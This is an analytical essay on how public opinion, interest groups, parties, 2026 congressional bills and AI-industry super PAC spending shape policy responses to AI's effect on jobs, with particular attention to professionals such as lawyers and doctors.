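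Middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups each seemed to influence policy when Gilens and Page examined them separately. When they put all three into a single statistical model, the effect of middle-income opinion almost vanished. Other things equal, a policy change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. An "affluent" household in their data had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which a successful accountant might earn, so the group was not limited to the very rich. Many of the professionals whose work is now exposed to AI would fall into it.

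Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The affluent also sometimes took the liberal side. Of the 23 clearly liberal or conservative changes that passed with their support and against the wishes of the middle, eight were liberal.

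Two groups can also rank policies in the same order while differing in how much they support each one. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40%, respectively, want a higher minimum wage. A politician who listened to either group would start with schools. Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that shared rankings like this are common even where the groups' support differs by more than ten percentage points.

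On AI, affluent and middle-income voters may not disagree much in the first place. In the OECD's 2024 survey, income made no significant difference to support for a robot tax. Organised groups might then matter more than the opinions of either. Gilens and Page measured the balance between groups as

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

Alignment is ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number of powerful groups strongly in favour and O is the number strongly opposed. A group with a milder view counts as half. With five groups opposed and none in favour, alignment is −1.79 and the estimated chance of adoption is 16%. With five in favour and none opposed, the chance is 47%. If three professional associations came out strongly in favour in the first case, alignment would rise to ln 4 − ln 6, or −0.41. A straight line between the two estimates would then give a chance of about 28%. The first few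 allies therefore make the most difference, and a change of view among doctors may have more effect once their association adopts it.

Gilens and Page and their critics agree that policy changes in the United States are easier to block than to make. Even when at least 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. This helps professions and copyright owners defend existing laws, but makes it harder for anyone to win a new benefit.

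### What politicians say about AI and work

Parties in most countries are talking about how to speed up AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 speeches that also dealt with work. They also used the model to classify whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. The model's judgments about which speeches were relevant matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

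Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about what Chueri and Törnberg call enablement and investment, meaning infrastructure, subsidies and other help for firms and public bodies to adopt AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8% and training 20.6%. Compensation made up only 2.3%, even though the category included unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
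|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | An opportunity in 80% to 86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |

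All the party families mentioned training at similar rates, probably because it is compatible with almost any view of the technology. Parties in government were more optimistic about AI than parties in opposition, though ideology made a bigger difference. Earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, yet radical-right politicians talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, stressing competitiveness and the danger of falling behind other countries.

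A lawyer who wants low taxes and strict limits on AI will therefore struggle to find a party that offers both. Conservatives and liberals are the most likely to offer low taxes, while support for strict limits comes mainly from the radical left, which tends to want higher taxes on people like lawyers. The lawyer is in the same position as Rehm's "cross-pressured" voters, except that the conflict involves limits on AI instead of welfare. Much of the enablement that parties of the right support is public spending, so they aren't offering a smaller state either. Growth and national investment accounted for 39.1% of all enablement mentions.

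The creative and media industries, a well-organised group of owners and professionals, do feature clearly in these debates. Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media accounted for 36.1% of what politicians said about regulating AI, ahead of safeguards against job loss at 27.2%. That is about 8% of all the responses in the study (36.1% of 21.8%), more than three times the share for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg treat these finer categories as exploratory because a program sorted the speeches into topics before people labelled them. But the result fits British musicians' success in getting Parliament's attention.

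Speeches are an early sign of what parties might do, and most of these came before AI had caused much visible job loss. Speeches about AI and work were also still rare, rising from roughly 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. The study covers only lower houses, so it leaves out the US Senate, where one of the strongest critics of AI companies sits.

### Why parties held back

Voters seemed to want more intervention than parties were offering. In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who had not read any political message, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24% could say that language models work by prediction.

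The other respondents read one of three versions of a statement by an invented politician, who promised new jobs and policies to promote AI (optimistic), protection for workers from AI (pessimistic), or some of both (balanced). All respondents could then choose one of three petitions along the same lines, or none. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
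|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that the government should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves. The other two statements made people slightly less willing to sign a petition. The statements also tended to weaken the views people already held. The pessimistic one mostly worried people who had been hopeful, while the optimistic one reassured people who had been worried. Of the people who went on to sign a real petition online, 52% chose the balanced one.

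Battiston and colleagues use their findings to explain why parties had said so little about AI. Populist parties look for issues that divide voters and mobilise their own supporters, but talking about AI seemed to push people towards the middle. Mainstream parties struggled to win support for their usual remedies. A warning about AI raised support for redistribution no more than an optimistic message did, so a centre-left party would gain little from issuing one. Nobody yet knew who the losers would be, either, so a party might promise to protect translators and later find that accountants needed more help.

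The explanation is plausible for 2024, but it rests on a few paragraphs from a politician with no party and no record. A real campaign repeats its message for months and can point to people who have lost their jobs. Among people in occupations highly exposed to AI, the statements did increase the division between supporters of the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, an exception that matters for professionals. A party that aimed its message at those occupations might get a stronger reaction than one speaking to the whole country.

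### Bills in Congress

By 2026 some American politicians were no longer reluctant to intervene. On 25 March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide. The pause would end only when Congress passed a law expressly ending it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Under the terms described in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that law would have to ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in the economic gains, and that data centres don't raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment.

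Local bans leave companies free to build elsewhere, but this bill would stop them from building anywhere in the country. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which would make it harder to build abroad. The bill could therefore slow the technology, and it would give AI companies a reason to accept a law that shared their gains with workers, since they couldn't expand without one.

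The AI Data Center Moratorium Act has little support in Congress. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, lists nine cosponsors, all Democrats, in a House of 435 members. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), carried by WRTV, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

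Other Democrats want to tax AI. In August Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes.) A firm that runs a freely available model to cut its own labour costs would itself pay the tax. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, and the tax rate would rise if unemployment did. Gene Sperling, who has argued for much the same use of AI's gains, helped announce the bill.

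A tax like this would do less for a lawyer than for a clerk. Suppose that AI can do either job for $30,000 a year and that a 20% tax raises the cost to $36,000. An employer who pays a clerk $35,000 would now keep the clerk, while one who pays a lawyer $200,000 would still save $164,000 by using AI. A job in elder care would also pay much less than a lawyer earns, though it might match a clerk's salary.

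Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the energy that data centres use. She also objects that employers pay payroll tax on workers but get tax breaks for buying technology, the Miami Herald reports. The payroll tax is a smaller share of high salaries, because most of it applies only to the first $184,500. An employer pays 7.65% on a salary of $50,000 and about 5.3% on one of $300,000.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that Senator Ron Wyden is interested in taxing technology companies to fund a wage-security programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. This is the idea closest to what a professional should want according to the insurance models, but its value to a high earner would depend on whether payments rose with past salary or stopped at a low cap. Some people in the technology industry also support taxing AI, which is consistent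 with the preference for taxes over regulation that founders reported to researchers in 2017.

Congress has made more progress on electricity costs than on jobs. In September, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating a broader bill. Greenwood (2026) explains in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* that this bill would make AI companies and developers pay for the power and grid improvements their data centres need. It would also speed up approval of big energy projects, which could help the industry build.

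This progress fits part of Battiston and colleagues' explanation. A household can see its electricity bill rise and blame a nearby data centre, so politicians know who is losing and what to promise them. They have much more difficulty telling which professionals will lose from AI, or when.

### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports candidates it considers pro-AI and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safety rules. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, so the AI industry was funding both sides.

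The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it, about 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, which is in Manhattan and is one of the richest in the country. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

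Primary voters choose between candidates on many grounds, and Bores had a strong opponent in Micah Lasher, so the result does not establish that affluent voters rejected regulation. The race could still influence other legislators, who now know how much money may be spent on their races if they write a similar bill. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

Pro-industry groups then became more careful. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed in those contested races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

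Accounts of the election often cite a larger total of $250 million, which White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted from AI and cryptocurrency companies together. Their side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. In those 12 races, $74.7 million was spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. Most of the other races were in safe seats, where their candidates would have won anyway. The figures show that technology companies' money did not guarantee wins in close races that year, but they can't be used to separate voters' feelings about AI from their feelings about cryptocurrency.

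Democrats won control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits some of their victories to anger over data centres. That is hard to prove, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections whatever the issues are. Industry groups may also have lost because they backed Republicans in a bad year for the party. Still, candidates had little reason to think that attacking AI companies would lose them votes, and some campaigners wanted them to fear losing votes if they didn't. In October, Guardrails Action warned that politicians who did not commit to safety rules would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

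### Where the professions were

Lawyers and doctors have little visible role in this national politics. A press release from Casar's office lists unions for teachers and public employees among his bill's supporters, along with two progressive campaign groups, but no association of lawyers or doctors. The office chose which supporters to name, so the omission doesn't prove that these associations oppose the tax, but it does suggest that they weren't leading the campaign for it.

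Progressive politicians have mostly aimed their arguments at people outside these wealthy groups. A poll described in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* covered about 2,500 working-class voters and included no sample of professionals. It found that 73% feared AI would cause job losses, 84% supported free training for displaced workers and 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers. The group behind the poll, Working Families Power, wants the government to act, and questions like these seldom mention costs. Even so, a Democrat reading the results would expect to win more votes by helping warehouse staff than by helping radiologists.

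The professions may not mind, because their licensing rules are mostly set by states. A professional body can defend those rules without joining a national argument about jobs or allying itself with people who want to raise its members' taxes. This would change if Congress passed an AI law that overrode the states, because doctors and lawyers would then have a great deal to lose in Washington. Gilens and Page's estimates suggest that their associations would be useful allies for whichever side they joined.
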